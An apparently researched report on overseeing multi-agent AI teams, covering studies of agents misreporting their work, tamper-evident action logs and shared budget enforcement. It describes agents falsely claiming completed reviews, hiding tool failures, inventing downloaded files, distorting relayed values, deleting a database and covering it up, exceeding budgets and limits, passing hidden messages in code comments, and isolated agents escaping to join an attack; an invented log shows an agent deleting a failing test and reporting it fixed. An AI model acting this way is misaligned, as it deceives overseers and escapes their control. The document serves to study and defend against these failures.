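Requiring helpers raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of planted defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. False claims fell from 60.5% to 50.3%, while omissions roughly doubled.

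The number of misleading reports still fell, from 276 to 183 per 600 runs, because many more reviews were complete. The higher rate among incomplete reviews may partly reflect smaller gaps, since an agent that missed only two files out of 519 may be less likely to mention them. The lead agent may also have lacked information about which files its helpers skipped and passed on their summaries unchecked. The increase in the rate came from Anthropic's models. OpenAI's models already gave misleading reports on more than 90% of their incomplete reviews without helpers, and the rate stayed above 90% with helpers. More capable models in either family were no more likely to disclose a gap.

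### Broken tools and missing files

OverclaimBench tests whether agents are open about work they could have done but didn't. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested what agents report when something prevents them from doing the work. They borrowed the idea from research on human organisations, in which subordinates hide bad news from their superiors. Write g for the goal, τ for the full record of the run and R for the final report. Let Φ be 1 if its inputs indicate success and 0 if they indicate failure. Upward deception occurs when

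Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

that is, when the report indicates success and the record shows failure. This definition doesn't require any intent to deceive.

Guo and colleagues wrote 200 tasks with five kinds of obstacle and ran them on 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The rates below are averages over the models, with the lowest and highest in the last column.

| Obstacle | What the agent failed to disclose | Average | Range |
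|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool is broken | That it couldn't read the file | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file doesn't contain the answer | That the information was missing | 76.4% | 55.0–90.0% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one sits beside it | That it used the other file | 53.6% | 2.5–90.0% |
| There is no download tool | That the download failed | 72.0% | 30.0–97.5% |
| The file to download doesn't exist | That the download failed | 60.7% | 0.0–82.5% |

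In 45% of runs where the requested file didn't exist, the agents wrote one themselves and passed it off as the download. This figure is conservative, because Guo and colleagues counted an agent as honest if its message or the invented file contained any hint that the contents were made up.

In several of the published logs, the failure was clearly visible to the agent. One agent searched for the dose of a drug, and its log contains the line "Dose found: None". It then reported a specific dose with a plausible explanation. The agent probably had not forgotten the failed search, which came shortly before the answer.

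GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the 11 models tested, which is a weakness. The models are also old by now, and several have successors. But the obstacles they faced are ordinary. If D can't open a vendor's price list and reports a price anyway, the clinic's manager may choose a calendar service based on an invented number.

### Reports that benefit the reporter

Workers from different makers may also gain from a false report. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, built a small game with such a conflict of interest. Two drones explore a grid whose cells are worth between −1 and 2 points. Each round, a coordinator picks four target cells and sends their values only to the first drone, which reports them to the second. The second drone uses that report to choose a cell, and the first then takes one of the others. Both are told to maximise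 the team's score first and their own score second.

In eight games of four rounds each, the first drone reported 128 values, of which 72 (56.25%) were false. The false share ranged from 37.5% to 75% per game. In one round, the first drone reported a cell worth 2 as worth 0, and a cell worth 1 as worth 2. The second drone took the overrated cell, leaving the better one for the first. The team still earned 3 points from the two cells, the most possible that round, so the coordinator couldn't have detected the lie from the score.

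Huang and colleagues interpret this as a calculated response to the incentives. The experiment can't establish that, because they didn't run the game without the private payoff, and careless relaying would also produce some wrong values. It shows that a worker with sole access to some information can distort it often, and that good team results don't prove the reports were accurate.

*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares how agents behave with and without an inducement to deceive, a comparison the drone game lacks. Each of its 1,532 tasks has two versions. The neutral version contains routine requirements, and the other adds one of four inducements: pressure (missing the deadline may get the agent replaced), an incentive such as a better ranking, an opportunity created by weak checks, or a conflict between goals. The facts, files and tools are otherwise the same. Averaged over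 nine models, the share of runs that the judge classed as deceptive was higher with the inducements in all three families of tasks.

| Tasks | Neutral version | With an inducement |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 9.8% | 51.3% |
| Writing and testing code | 9.7% | 37.3% |
| Long projects with changing facts | 31.3% | 87.0% |

An agent's record under neutral conditions was a poor guide to its behaviour under inducement. Grok 4.5 deceived in 3.1% of the neutral long projects and 99.6% of the induced ones. Even GPT 5.6-Sol, which did best on the induced long projects, deceived in 47.8% of them. A manager that tries out a new worker on routine jobs may therefore learn little about how honestly it will report when a deadline is close.

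In the tool-use tasks, every kind of inducement raised the rate for every model. Incentives had the largest effect on eight of the nine models, and pressure had the smallest effect on seven. Many managers unintentionally set up something close to the opportunity condition. In one example, the system checks only that the attachments are present and does not verify the agent's claim that it reviewed them.

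Some of the conflict tasks nearly instruct the agent to deceive. In one, a department wants the original conclusion kept and the review not reopened, so an agent that hides contrary evidence is partly doing as it was told. Crude inducements can also backfire. When Xu and colleagues combined all four inducements, Claude Opus 5 refused the task much more often, so its deception rate was 19.3%, compared with 58.7% with an incentive alone.

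Claude Fable 5 was the judge here and agreed with the combined verdict of human annotators in 97 of 100 sampled cases. That is stronger evidence that a model judge is reliable than OverclaimBench has, though the 100 cases are a small sample of the runs.

### Reports in real use

All these tasks are artificial, which limits how widely the rates apply. Smyth and colleagues used large folders and scattered evidence partly because simpler collections didn't reliably make agents overclaim. Their 80.4% rate therefore applies to long, tedious reviews, and a manager shouldn't expect the same rate when it asks B to change the colour of a button.

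*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 20,574 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. It identifies 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by saying that a feature, test or deployment had succeeded when the developer could see that it hadn't. In more than a quarter of these misreports, the agent also broke an explicit instruction from the developer.

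The 22.58% is a share of the episodes in which a developer objected, so it doesn't give the share of sessions or reports that were false. There could be many more false reports than the episodes suggest, because a false report that nobody noticed leaves no objection in the log. A model also sorted the episodes here, though two human experts who checked 200 of them found 93% to be genuine failures.

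Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes of all kinds became rarer per message, but the share involving misreporting grew. Part of that growth may come from a shift towards command-line agents, where misreporting is more common (26.66% of episodes, against 20.36% in code editors). The upward trend wasn't statistically significant within either group.

The best-known case happened in July 2025 on Replit, a platform where an AI agent builds software from a user's requests. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, retells it from a report in Fortune. Lemkin, an investor, was building a product on top of a contacts database and had written his main restrictions in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and created about 4,000 fake user records to cover the damage. When Lemkin asked whether the data could be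 recovered, the agent wrongly told him it couldn't. Xu and colleagues, citing The Register, add that according to the user, the agent had also fabricated test results to conceal failures.

These details come from the user's account as reported in the press, and the idea that the agent was covering up is an interpretation. The agent may have been mistaken about whether the data could be recovered. A log of its actions would have shown the deletion and the fake records, but not that the statement about recovery was false, because that depended on what the platform could do. Checking the statement required trying to restore the data.

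### What instructions and training change

Telling agents to report problems helps. Guo and colleagues added an instruction not to guess or simulate results and to report anything unusual promptly. The rate of undisclosed failures fell from 63.8% to 25.0% for DeepSeek-v3.1-terminus, from 77.5% to 30.0% for GLM-4.5 and from 83.3% to 50.0% for Kimi-k2. They describe these reductions as limited, though the rate fell by more than half for two of the three models, which is a lot for one added instruction. Even so, a manager couldn't rely on a worker's reports when the rate of undisclosed failures is still 25% or higher.

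The form of the report matters too. Many of the tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one choice from a list. Dropping that requirement lowered the rate of undisclosed failures by 22.5 to 40 points in the same three models. A fixed format may leave an agent nowhere to say that it couldn't open the file. When a manager prescribes the fields of a report, as Codex allows, it makes sense to include one for what went wrong, although Guo and colleagues didn't test this.

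Asking agents for the right information doesn't always produce an accurate report. The OverclaimBench prompts asked agents to explain how they had scoped their reviews, but most agents with incomplete reviews still gave a misleading account.

Training may be part of the cause. Smyth and colleagues suggest that when graders see only a convincing final message, agents may score lower for admitting a gap than for claiming to have finished, so they learn to claim completeness. The training tasks may also have been so easy that agents always did the work they reported. In that case, training would never have separated doing the work from saying it was done, and the difference would appear only when the work gets tedious. The experiment doesn't test either explanation.

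OpenAI has tried to train its models not to make false claims about their work. According to Smyth and colleagues, it traced such claims by o3, an earlier model, to graders that rewarded attempts that only looked successful. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. Guo and colleagues' results for GPT-5, which had this kind of training, are mixed. When the file to download didn't exist, GPT-5 always disclosed the failure, while the older GPT-4.1 hid it in 42.5% of runs. But when the file-reading tool was broken, GPT-5 hid the failure in 62.5% of runs, compared with 27.5% for GPT-4.1.

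The GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came out after that training, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading. The benchmark's tasks were possible but long, so an agent that has learned to admit when a task is impossible may not have learned to admit that it stopped early.

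## Recording actions outside the worker

A manager that can't rely on a worker's report needs a record that the worker doesn't write. The harness can keep this record because it runs every tool call. But the record is only as trustworthy as the software that keeps it, and computer security has had a standard for such software since the 1970s.

### The reference monitor

In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) examined how to secure US Air Force computers that people with different security clearances used at the same time. Some users could write their own programs, and any user might be an attacker with legitimate access. Anderson proposed a *reference monitor* that checks whether a program's user has permission whenever the program tries to use data, another program or a device.

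Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must always be invoked, even for the operating system's own actions, which ran with memory protection suspended on most machines of the time. It must be tamper-proof, because nobody can vouch for checks that an attacker can alter. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test. Operating systems already had 100,000 or more instructions, too many for anyone to validate, so he wanted the security functions in a small, separate core.

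A harness that keeps records has to meet the same requirements. If a worker can act without going through the harness, the record lacks those actions, and a reader can't tell from it that anything is missing. If the log is an ordinary file on the machine where worker C runs its commands, C may be able to edit it, so the log belongs on another machine or under an account that C's commands can't use.

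Keeping a modern harness small is harder because it does much more than keep records, but the recording part can be small. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype with about 1,500 lines of Python. One person could read all of it, but it still depends on the Python interpreter and the operating system.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose C has a failing test and its model asks to delete the test file. With a recorder like the one Bindschaedler and colleagues built, the call goes through these steps:

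1. C's model proposes the call. The recorder stores the tool's name and its arguments as the model gave them.
2. The harness checks the proposal against its rules. The recorder notes which rules applied, which version of them was in force, and whether the verdict was to allow the call, deny it or refer it to a person. If a person approved the call, the recorder notes who it was and what prompt they saw.
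3. The harness runs the call, and the recorder stores the exact command that the harness sent.
4. The tool returns a result. The recorder stores it, along with any error or change of state.
5. The recorder adds all this as one entry to an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.
6. When C files its report, the manager compares it with the log.

The entry also lists the documents C used, the software versions involved and the agent that asked for the work, if there was one.

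Recording the proposal, the verdict and the execution separately helps to locate a fault. If a file is wrongly deleted, the record shows whether the harness allowed the deletion, which means the rules were too loose, or denied it, which means the harness has a bug. In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) built a harness around separating what a model proposes from what the host program authorises, partly because without structured records the host may be unable to identify which call caused a failure. They claim no formal guarantee of safety.

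When the harness writes each log entry also matters. If it waits for the result before writing anything and crashes during the call, the test file may be gone with no trace in the log. Writing the proposal first and adding the result later ensures that a crash leaves an unfinished entry that someone can investigate.

Separate fields also make a long log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in an artificial log and looked for the one entry in which a safety rule had evaluated a destructive command. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a query on the policy field returned just the correct entry. Plain text is a weak baseline, though, and they didn't compare their recorder with an established auditing product.

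### Comparing the report with the record

Here is an invented extract from C's log:

```
No.  Call                                Verdict   Result
41   run_tests all                       allowed   38 passed, 1 failed (double_booking)
42   read_file tests/double_booking      allowed   52 lines
43   delete_file tests/double_booking    allowed   deleted
44   run_tests all                       allowed   38 passed, 0 failed
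45   send_email calendar vendor          refused   needs approval
```

C then reports: "I ran the full test suite and fixed the one failing test. All 39 tests now pass."

The manager can check each claim in the report against the log. Entries 41 and 44 confirm that C ran the full suite. The other two claims are false. The log contains no edit between those two runs, so C did not fix the test, and entry 44 records 38 passing tests, not 39.

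This check would have found no problem if C had written only "The full test suite passes", because entry 44 supports that claim. To catch the omission, the manager has to start from the log. It pulls out every entry that matches the clinic's list of actions that matter, then looks for each one in the report. Entry 43 records a change to a file, which is on the list but missing from the report. In entry 45, C tried to email an outsider and the harness blocked the email, so whether C should have reported this depends on whether the manager asked to hear about attempts.

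A program can do much of this, such as comparing test counts or listing deleted files, but deciding whether "fixed" is a fair word for an edit takes judgement. Smyth and colleagues divided the work similarly. They used text matching to establish which files an agent had seen, and a model without access to the log to judge what the report claimed.

### How hash chaining exposes later edits

An append-only log is still data on a disk, and someone with enough access can change it. Hash chaining makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short, fixed-length fingerprint. Changing one character of the data changes the fingerprint, and it isn't feasible to find different data with the same one. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for authorising agents' tool calls, computes the fingerprint of each log entry as

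hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, i, eᵢ)

where H is the hash function, eᵢ the content of entry i and hᵢ₋₁ the fingerprint of the entry before it. Each fingerprint therefore depends on the whole log up to that point. The software must always write the content in the same format, or a harmless difference in the order of the fields would look like tampering.

If someone changes entry 43 from `delete_file` to `read_file`, the entry no longer matches its fingerprint, h₄₃. They can compute a new h₄₃, but entry 44 still contains the old one, so they also have to redo entry 44 and every entry after it. Anyone who recomputes the chain from the start will find the first entry that doesn't match, unless the intruder has redone all the later entries too. In that case, only a copy of the latest fingerprint kept elsewhere will reveal the change. aiAuthZ can export the latest fingerprint so that its operators can store it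 where it can't be overwritten.

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured what each layer of protection adds by tampering with an artificial log of 10,000 entries at ten positions, including the last two. The table shows the share of changes that a checking program detected.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain with sealed batches | Batches plus outside copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
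| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed changes to the last entry because no later entry depended on it. The recorder catches them by sealing every 100 entries as a batch with its own fingerprint. Since 10,000 divides evenly by 100, the last entry in the test belonged to a sealed batch. In a running log, the newest entry usually isn't in a sealed batch yet, so the 100% result overstates its protection. The bottom row covers an operator who keeps two histories and shows them to different people. Each is consistent on its own, so a checker needs an outside copy to tell which came first.

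This protection adds little overhead. Recording an entry took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. For the outside copies, Bindschaedler and colleagues used a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, and projected a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 entries. They consider the blockchain worthwhile mainly for organisations that have no trusted third party in common. They think a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for a company's internal audits.

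*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that users of an append-only log must still trust its operator. If the clinic rents worker D from a company that runs D in its own harness, that company writes the record. The clinic can keep copies of the fingerprints to check that the company hasn't changed old entries, but it can't check that the entries were true or complete when written. An intruder who controls the recording machine can likewise write false entries with valid fingerprints.

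### Actions inside scripts and outside services

A script may appear in the log as a single call, however much it does. The harness can save the script's text, but the text doesn't always show what happened, since a script can download more code or start other programs. *AgentSight* (2025) describes the limits of two kinds of monitoring. Tracing the agent's application records its prompts and tool calls but misses actions outside the application's own process. Monitoring the operating system captures those actions but not the agent's intent, so it can't distinguish harmless actions from malicious ones.

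Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) built Agent-Warden, a recorder that runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. It marks the agent's process, any program that a marked program starts, any file that a marked program writes to, and any program that later reads a marked file. In the test, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and a separate program on the same machine later read the file. Langfuse, a widely used tracing tool, logged the agent's own activity but not the link to the later program. Both versions of Agent-Warden recovered the whole chain in all 30 runs on each of two machines, while slowing the test workload by 0.2% to 3.5%.

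The test used one scenario with a known answer, so it doesn't show how much Agent-Warden would catch in ordinary work. The recorder follows only processes and ordinary file operations. It doesn't record network connections, so it would miss a script that sends patient data straight to another computer. It also misses programs that write to files through memory. Recording what a script does is still easier than preventing it, because the recorder doesn't have to decide whether to allow each step before it happens.

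Recorders on the clinic's machines can't capture what happens inside an outside service. When D asks the booking service to send appointment reminders, the harness logs the request and the reply, perhaps "accepted". The service's own records show how many reminders it then sent, if any. D has only the reply, so the manager has to get that information from the service or from the patients.

### Channels that bypass the harness

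Bindschaedler and colleagues say they don't aim for a complete record. Their recorder protects the entries it receives, but it can't detect actions that never reach it. A designer can narrow this gap by closing routes that bypass the recorder, for example by running each worker in a container that allows only approved network connections, as Smyth and colleagues did in their tests. When another company runs the harness, the manager also needs assurance that the recorder is switched on. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest using hardware that can prove to outsiders which software it is running, but they haven't built this.

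Isolation can also fail. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

A channel between agents can also stay hidden even when the harness records every call. If agent A leaves instructions for agent B in a comment in the server code, the log shows A editing a file and B reading it, both normal actions. A manager that reviews only the team's official mailbox won't find the exchange. To find it, the manager would have to read the edit and know that a comment can serve as a message.

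### Harnesses that record helpers differently

Gaps in a record can make an honest worker look dishonest. The command-line tools in Smyth and colleagues' tests store subagent activity in different ways. Claude Sonnet 5 delegated work in 61 of its 100 runs and Claude Fable 5 in 44, so subagents did a large part of the reading. The team collected the subagents' sessions and merged them into the main log before measuring anything. Otherwise, files that only a subagent had read would have counted as unread, and a true claim of full coverage would have looked false.

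The manager of a mixed team needs the same kind of merging for each maker's harness, and it has to redo the work when a maker changes its format. A common format would help. Bindschaedler and colleagues mention a draft for one at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. (Linking records along a chain of delegation raises further problems, since each worker in the chain may belong to a different organisation.)

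### Reasoning text as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a harness may be able to save it. The saved reasoning can help a manager tell a lie from a mistake.

A worker's written reasoning is weaker evidence than the action record, however. Entry 43 shows that the file is gone, because the harness ran the deletion and received the result. If the worker writes "I will restore this test later", that shows only that the model produced those words. Smyth and colleagues cite two earlier studies, from 2023 and 2025, in which models' written reasoning left out what had driven their answers. Suspicious reasoning is therefore a good reason to look more closely at a worker, but a worker whose reasoning looks innocent may still have done something wrong.

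Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning text out of their recorder. Its form varies between model makers and versions, it can contain private information, and a maker's contract may forbid customers from logging it. A manager using models from five makers might get reasoning from some workers and not others, so any check that depends on it would cover only part of the team.

### When a true record goes out of date

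A log entry describes what was true when the harness wrote it. Suppose B enters the clinic's holiday closures in the booking service, and the harness logs that the service saved them. Overnight, the service restores an old backup and the closures disappear. The log entry and B's report still accurately describe what B did, but patients can now book appointments on days when the clinic is closed.

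Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, tested this kind of failure on a simulated telephone company's help desk, where the customer controls the phone and the agent controls the settings on the company's side. In 15 runs of each setup, Heng silently undid a change after the agent had completed it, and the benchmark's own grader scored the final result from 0 to 1. Agents with no extra checks averaged 0.00, and agents whose harness checked the company's rules before each change averaged 0.07. Agents averaged 1.00 with a monitor that kept checking whether the completed change still held and notified the agent when it didn't.

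The ordinary checks did so badly because they run only when an agent requests a change. These agents treated their work as finished and requested no more changes, so nothing triggered the checks.

Heng also tested the reverse problem, in which a fact the agent had read changed before the agent acted on it. With ordinary checks, the agent acted on the outdated figure in all 10 runs. It never did so when the harness also checked that the information was still current. The benchmark's grader gave full marks to the runs with ordinary checks, so a manager that looked only at the score would have missed the problem.

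Heng injected these failures, so the scores show what happens when a change is undone, not how often changes are undone in practice. All runs used one model, OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, and only three tasks included silent reversals. Heng adds that any program that kept checking the completed change would work as well as this monitor.

For the clinic, such a program could look up the closures every hour and compare them with what B entered. Someone would first have to list the results that need to stay true, and someone would have to act on the program's notices. In Heng's study, the agent repaired the change in all 15 runs, though nothing in the design forced it to. If the worker that made the change has left the team, the manager has to pass the notice to another worker.

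## Keeping a team within a shared budget

The clinic's team has a total budget of 100 dollars, which it must never exceed. One approach is to have every worker check the team's current spending before each paid call. The team can still overspend, even if every worker checks honestly and gets the arithmetic right.

### How careful workers overspend together

Suppose the team has spent 94 dollars of a 100-dollar budget, and each of the four workers is about to make a model call that could cost up to 3 dollars. Each worker checks the total, sees that 6 dollars remain, and makes its call. If all four calls start before any of the charges are recorded, the total can reach 94 + 4 × 3 = 106 dollars.

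Heng proves that two or more agents can overspend any budget they share if each checks its spending independently. For example, with a budget of 10 dollars and nothing spent, two agents can each make a valid purchase of 6 dollars and together spend 12.

A team can exceed a shared budget because the system checks the budget before each model call but records the charge afterward. The price of a call depends on how much text the model writes, so nobody knows it until the call ends. The recorded total therefore leaves out calls that are still running.

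The possible overshoot has a limit. Let B be the budget, S the recorded spending, k the largest number of calls that can run at once, and m the most that one call can cost. Suppose the harness starts a call whenever S is below B, and adds the cost to S when the call ends. Consider the last call that the harness ever starts. At that moment S is below B, and at most k calls, including the new one, are still missing from S. Each of them adds at most m, so

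final total < B + k × m

and the overshoot is less than k × m. For the clinic's team that is 4 × 3 = 12 dollars. The workers in the example were slightly more careful, because each also checked that its own call would fit (S + m ≤ B). This lowers the largest possible overshoot to (k − 1) × m, or 9 dollars, which the team would reach if all four workers checked when the total stood at 97.

The more careful rule never overspends when calls run one at a time. When several run at once, the bound is useful only if something limits both k and m. A worker that starts ten helpers raises k by ten unless the harness caps the number of simultaneous calls. The harness can limit m by capping the length of the model's output, but Khan (2026) warns in *Token Budgets* that this fails for some reasoning models, whose providers also charge for hidden reasoning that the cap doesn't cover.

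Khan reproduced the race with three workers using Claude Haiku 4.5. The limit was 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a US cent. Each worker estimated its call at 31 units, found that nothing had been spent yet and went ahead. The calls cost 23 units each, so the team spent 69. This happened in all 30 trials. Khan used the model's most predictable setting, which makes the trials close to repeats of a single trial. They confirm that the race can happen but don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary work.

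### Reserving money before each call

A ledger can close the gap by setting money aside before a call starts. It keeps two numbers, the amount spent and the amount reserved for calls still running:

```
before a call that could cost up to w:
    lock the ledger
    if spent + reserved + w <= limit:  add w to reserved, allow the call
    else:                              refuse the call
    unlock the ledger

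after the call, which cost c:
    lock the ledger
    subtract w from reserved, add c to spent
    unlock the ledger
```

Only one worker can hold the lock at a time, so no two workers can claim the same money. The ledger rejects any reservation that would push the total of spent and reserved money past the limit. As long as each call costs no more than its reservation, only a new reservation can raise that total, and it falls or stays the same when a call ends.

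When the team has spent 94 dollars, workers A and B each reserve 3, which brings the total to the 100-dollar limit. The ledger then rejects requests from C and D. If A's call ends up costing 1.20 dollars and B's costs 2.50, the team has spent 97.70 and has 2.30 left. C's 3-dollar call still doesn't fit, but a shorter call that costs at most 2.30 does.

A ledger like this can refuse calls that would have fit within the team's budget. When Khan added a lock and reservations to the three-worker test, no trial went over the limit, but only one worker got to make its call. Each call reserved 31 units, so two reservations exceeded the limit of 60, although two calls would have used only 46. If the refused workers had waited for the first refund and tried again, one of them could have made its call. A designer can therefore recover some of the refused work by accepting a delay.

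How much reserved money goes unspent depends on how well the harness can estimate the worst-case cost. Providers bill by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. Khan's default method estimates the token count from the length of the request and adds a margin. Over 5,190 calls, it reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5. A method that adapts to earlier calls lowered the median to 2.1. Exact token counts brought the ratio close to 1 but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to every reservation.

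Khan also ran a 40-task job with a 5-cent limit, using the Rig agent framework. The ledger allowed 22 calls and refused 18, and spending stopped at 4.04 cents. Reservations averaged 5.64 times the actual cost, or about 1.04 cents each, so the remaining 0.96 cents couldn't cover another one. At the actual cost, it would have paid for about five more calls.

According to Khan, the guarantee holds only if the estimate really is a worst case and the provider respects the output cap, reports charges truthfully, and doesn't raise its prices during the run. Several bug reports for one agent framework describe providers leaving usage out of their reports. A harness that relies on such a report refunds too much and lets the team overspend while the ledger shows it within budget.

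Programmers can easily forget the lock, so Khan proposes a budget type for the programming language Rust that makes code with this race fail to compile. An ordinary Python counter with a correct lock kept to the limit just as well.

### Quotas and safety margins

The manager can give each worker a fixed share of the budget, called a quota, instead of keeping a common ledger. If the quotas add up to 100 dollars and no worker exceeds its quota, the team can't spend more than that. Workers don't have to wait for each other or know what the others have spent.

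If a worker runs several calls at once, its helpers can race for its share just as the workers raced for the team's budget, so the harness still has to reserve money within each quota. When E replaces C, E should get only what remains of C's share, because a fresh share would take the total above 100 dollars.

The drawback of quotas is that one worker can't use another's leftover money. If the manager split the last 6 dollars equally, each worker would get 1.50 and none could make a 3-dollar call. The same thing happened in Khan's test, where each of the three workers had 20 units but estimated that its call would take 31, so the team spent nothing. When Khan raised the total to 100 units, each share grew to 33 and all three calls went ahead. Together they spent 69 units, the same amount that had earlier exceeded the limit of 60.

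A manager can also leave the race condition in place and stop new calls early enough to keep the overshoot within the budget. The overshoot is always below k × m, so if every harness starts calls only while the recorded total is below 100 − 12 = 88 dollars, the team will finish below 100 dollars. This requires no reservations, only a running total that every worker's harness can read. It leaves the most money unused when few workers are active. If only one worker is active near the end, its last call takes the total to at most 91 dollars, leaving at least 9 dollars unused.

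### A test with a limit of 20 commands

Heng compared these approaches on TeamBench, a benchmark in which a Planner writes a plan, an Executor runs commands and a Verifier checks the result. All the agents again ran on gpt-6-sol. One of the three tasks was a workflow in which the team could run commands 20 times in total.

The first attempt, with 27 runs, found no benefit from enforcement. Ordinary teams and teams with a guard each passed one run in nine. An audit after scoring showed that the parts of the experiment had counted different things. The task generator had set limits between 15 and 30, the grader applied a limit of 20, and the guard counted entries in an internal ledger that the task already limited. The teams had actually run between 22 and 67 commands. The clinic could make the same mistake if its ledger counted model charges while D spent the money on text messages.

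Heng then fixed the limit at 20, made the guard and the evaluator count the same commands, and ran 60 more trials, followed by 15 to test other forms of control. The table covers the workflow task, with five runs per arrangement. Progress is the average partial score, from 0 to 1.

| Arrangement | Runs over the limit | Commands run | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | 57–72 | 0.860 |
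| Team shown the live count | 4 of 5 | median 29 | not reported separately |
| Ledger that refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 | exactly 20 | 0.874 |
| Quotas of 14 for the Executor and 6 for the Verifier | 0 of 5 | at most 20 | 0.960 |

Showing the count cut the median number of commands from 70 to 29, but four of the five teams still broke the limit. In a separate set of runs with a live counter, four of five also went over. A guard that refused any command that would leave fewer than 5 remaining kept teams within the limit, but left part of the budget unused.

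The race described above probably doesn't explain why teams overspent when they could see the count. If each of the three agents ran one command at a time and checked the count first, the team could have gone over by at most two commands, but the median team went over by nine. These agents had an accurate count and kept going, so this was mainly a failure of voluntary compliance. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) cites earlier research that similarly found that single models often exceed a token budget stated in the prompt when it is tight.

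Enforcement didn't reduce progress in these runs. The ledger blocked 1 to 32 further attempts per run, but the ledger teams still scored slightly higher than ordinary teams that ran about three times as many commands. However, the grader also applied the limit, so part of that score may be credit for staying within it. The quota teams did best, fully passing 4 of 5 runs, compared with 2 of 5 for the ledger teams. Heng doesn't conclude that quotas are better, because only the ledger teams had to get the Verifier's approval and pass a repeated check before finishing.

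The zeros in the table follow from how the harness works, so they should hold for other models too. How often teams overspend when they can see the count has to be measured, and five runs are too few to estimate it precisely. Teams overspent in four of the five, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to nearly 100%. The study used one model, and its only author works at a company, Tote AI. An independent replication with several models would make the result much stronger.

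### Budgets in a delegation chain

Quotas become more complicated when workers hire helpers and pay them out of their own shares. Ye and Tan handle this by giving each worker a contract with seven parts:

C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ)

The last column of this table shows what the clinic's manager might write for worker C.

| Part | What it sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | The input the worker receives | The server code and page designs |
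| O | The form and minimum quality of the output | A test report that covers every page |
| S | The tools and skills it may use | Running tests and editing test files |
| R | A limit for each resource | 22 dollars, 500 tool calls |
| T | The start time and duration | Two hours from 9 a.m. |
| Φ | Success criteria, each with a weight | All booking tests pass |
| Ψ | Events that end the contract regardless | The money runs out, or the manager cancels |

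A contract starts as a draft and becomes active when the resources are available. It is then *fulfilled* if the total weight of the criteria the worker has met reaches a set threshold, *violated* if a resource runs out first, *expired* if time runs out, or *terminated* if someone cancels it. Each contract ends in exactly one of these states, so the harness can release unused money when that happens.

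A worker that hires helpers writes contracts for them, and the sum of their limits can't exceed its own:

Σ Rᵢ ≤ R_parent, for each resource separately

Ye and Tan call the rule that an agent can't hand out more budget than it holds a conservation law. It applies at every level, much as a worker can be barred from passing on permissions it doesn't have. If agent C holds 22 dollars and gives two helpers 8 dollars each, it keeps 6 for itself. Each helper can divide its 8 dollars further but can't increase them. The manager doesn't need to know how many helpers there are, because the whole branch below C can't receive more than 22 dollars.

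Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10–15% of the budget as a reserve and returning unspent money to it, to reduce the waste that fixed quotas cause. The clinic's manager might keep 12 dollars and give each worker 22. If C finishes after spending 15, its remaining 7 go into the reserve, which then holds 19 dollars for any worker that runs short.

The conservation law limits how much of the budget a worker can hand out, not how much the team uses. In Ye and Tan's design, a monitor adds up consumption after each call and stops a worker that has reached its limit. Because the check comes after the call, a single large call can still go over. Ye and Tan acknowledge this and suggest capping each call's output to keep the excess small.

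In one of Ye and Tan's four experiments, three agents (a researcher, an analyst and a report writer) worked through 50 topics, sharing 100,000 tokens per topic. The amounts allocated never exceeded the total, which Ye and Tan report as zero violations of the conservation law. But in one trial an agent with an allowance of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it. If every agent overran by that proportion, the team would exceed its budget even though each allocation obeyed the law.

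In another experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems while another reviewed it. Contracts cut average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, and the success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.9%. Ye and Tan point out that this fall isn't statistically significant, but with 70 problems a real loss of that size could easily go undetected. The saving is also weak evidence that the token limit works, because the limit was 50,000 and the average run under contract used 7% of it. Most of the saving probably came from the contracts' other changes, which cut the maximum number of revision rounds from six to three and told the agents how much they had used.

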